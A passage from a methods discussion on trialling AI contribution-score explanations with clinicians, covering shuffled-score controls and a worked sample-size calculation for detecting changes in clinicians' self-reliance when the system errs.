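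A first trial of contribution scores could still use written cases. Every clinician would see the same recommendations and passages, and the researchers would randomly assign the highlighting: none, sentences relevant to the question, text with high contribution scores, or the same scores shuffled among the sentences. The insulin researchers used a similar control. They shuffled the links between patient features and their contributions, asked experts to confirm that none of the shuffled explanations made clinical sense by chance, and didn't tell the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. If clinicians made equally good decisions with shuffled and real scores, the information in the scores wouldn't be helping them.

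Such a trial would need many wrong recommendations. A standard formula gives the number of decisions needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial comparing two groups would need about 325 decisions per group, or 650 in total, to detect a rise in relative self-reliance from 65% to 75%. Only decisions in which the clinician starts out right and the system is wrong count towards this total. CORA's study produced 48 of them from 736 decisions, so a trial with the same proportion would need about 10,000 decisions. If the researchers made half the recommendations wrong, and clinicians started out right on about half of those, as they did with CORA, roughly 2,500 decisions would be enough. That is about 156 physicians with 16 cases each, and somewhat more to allow for repeated answers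 from the same person and to the same question. However, clinicians who see so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be of a system that is usually right.
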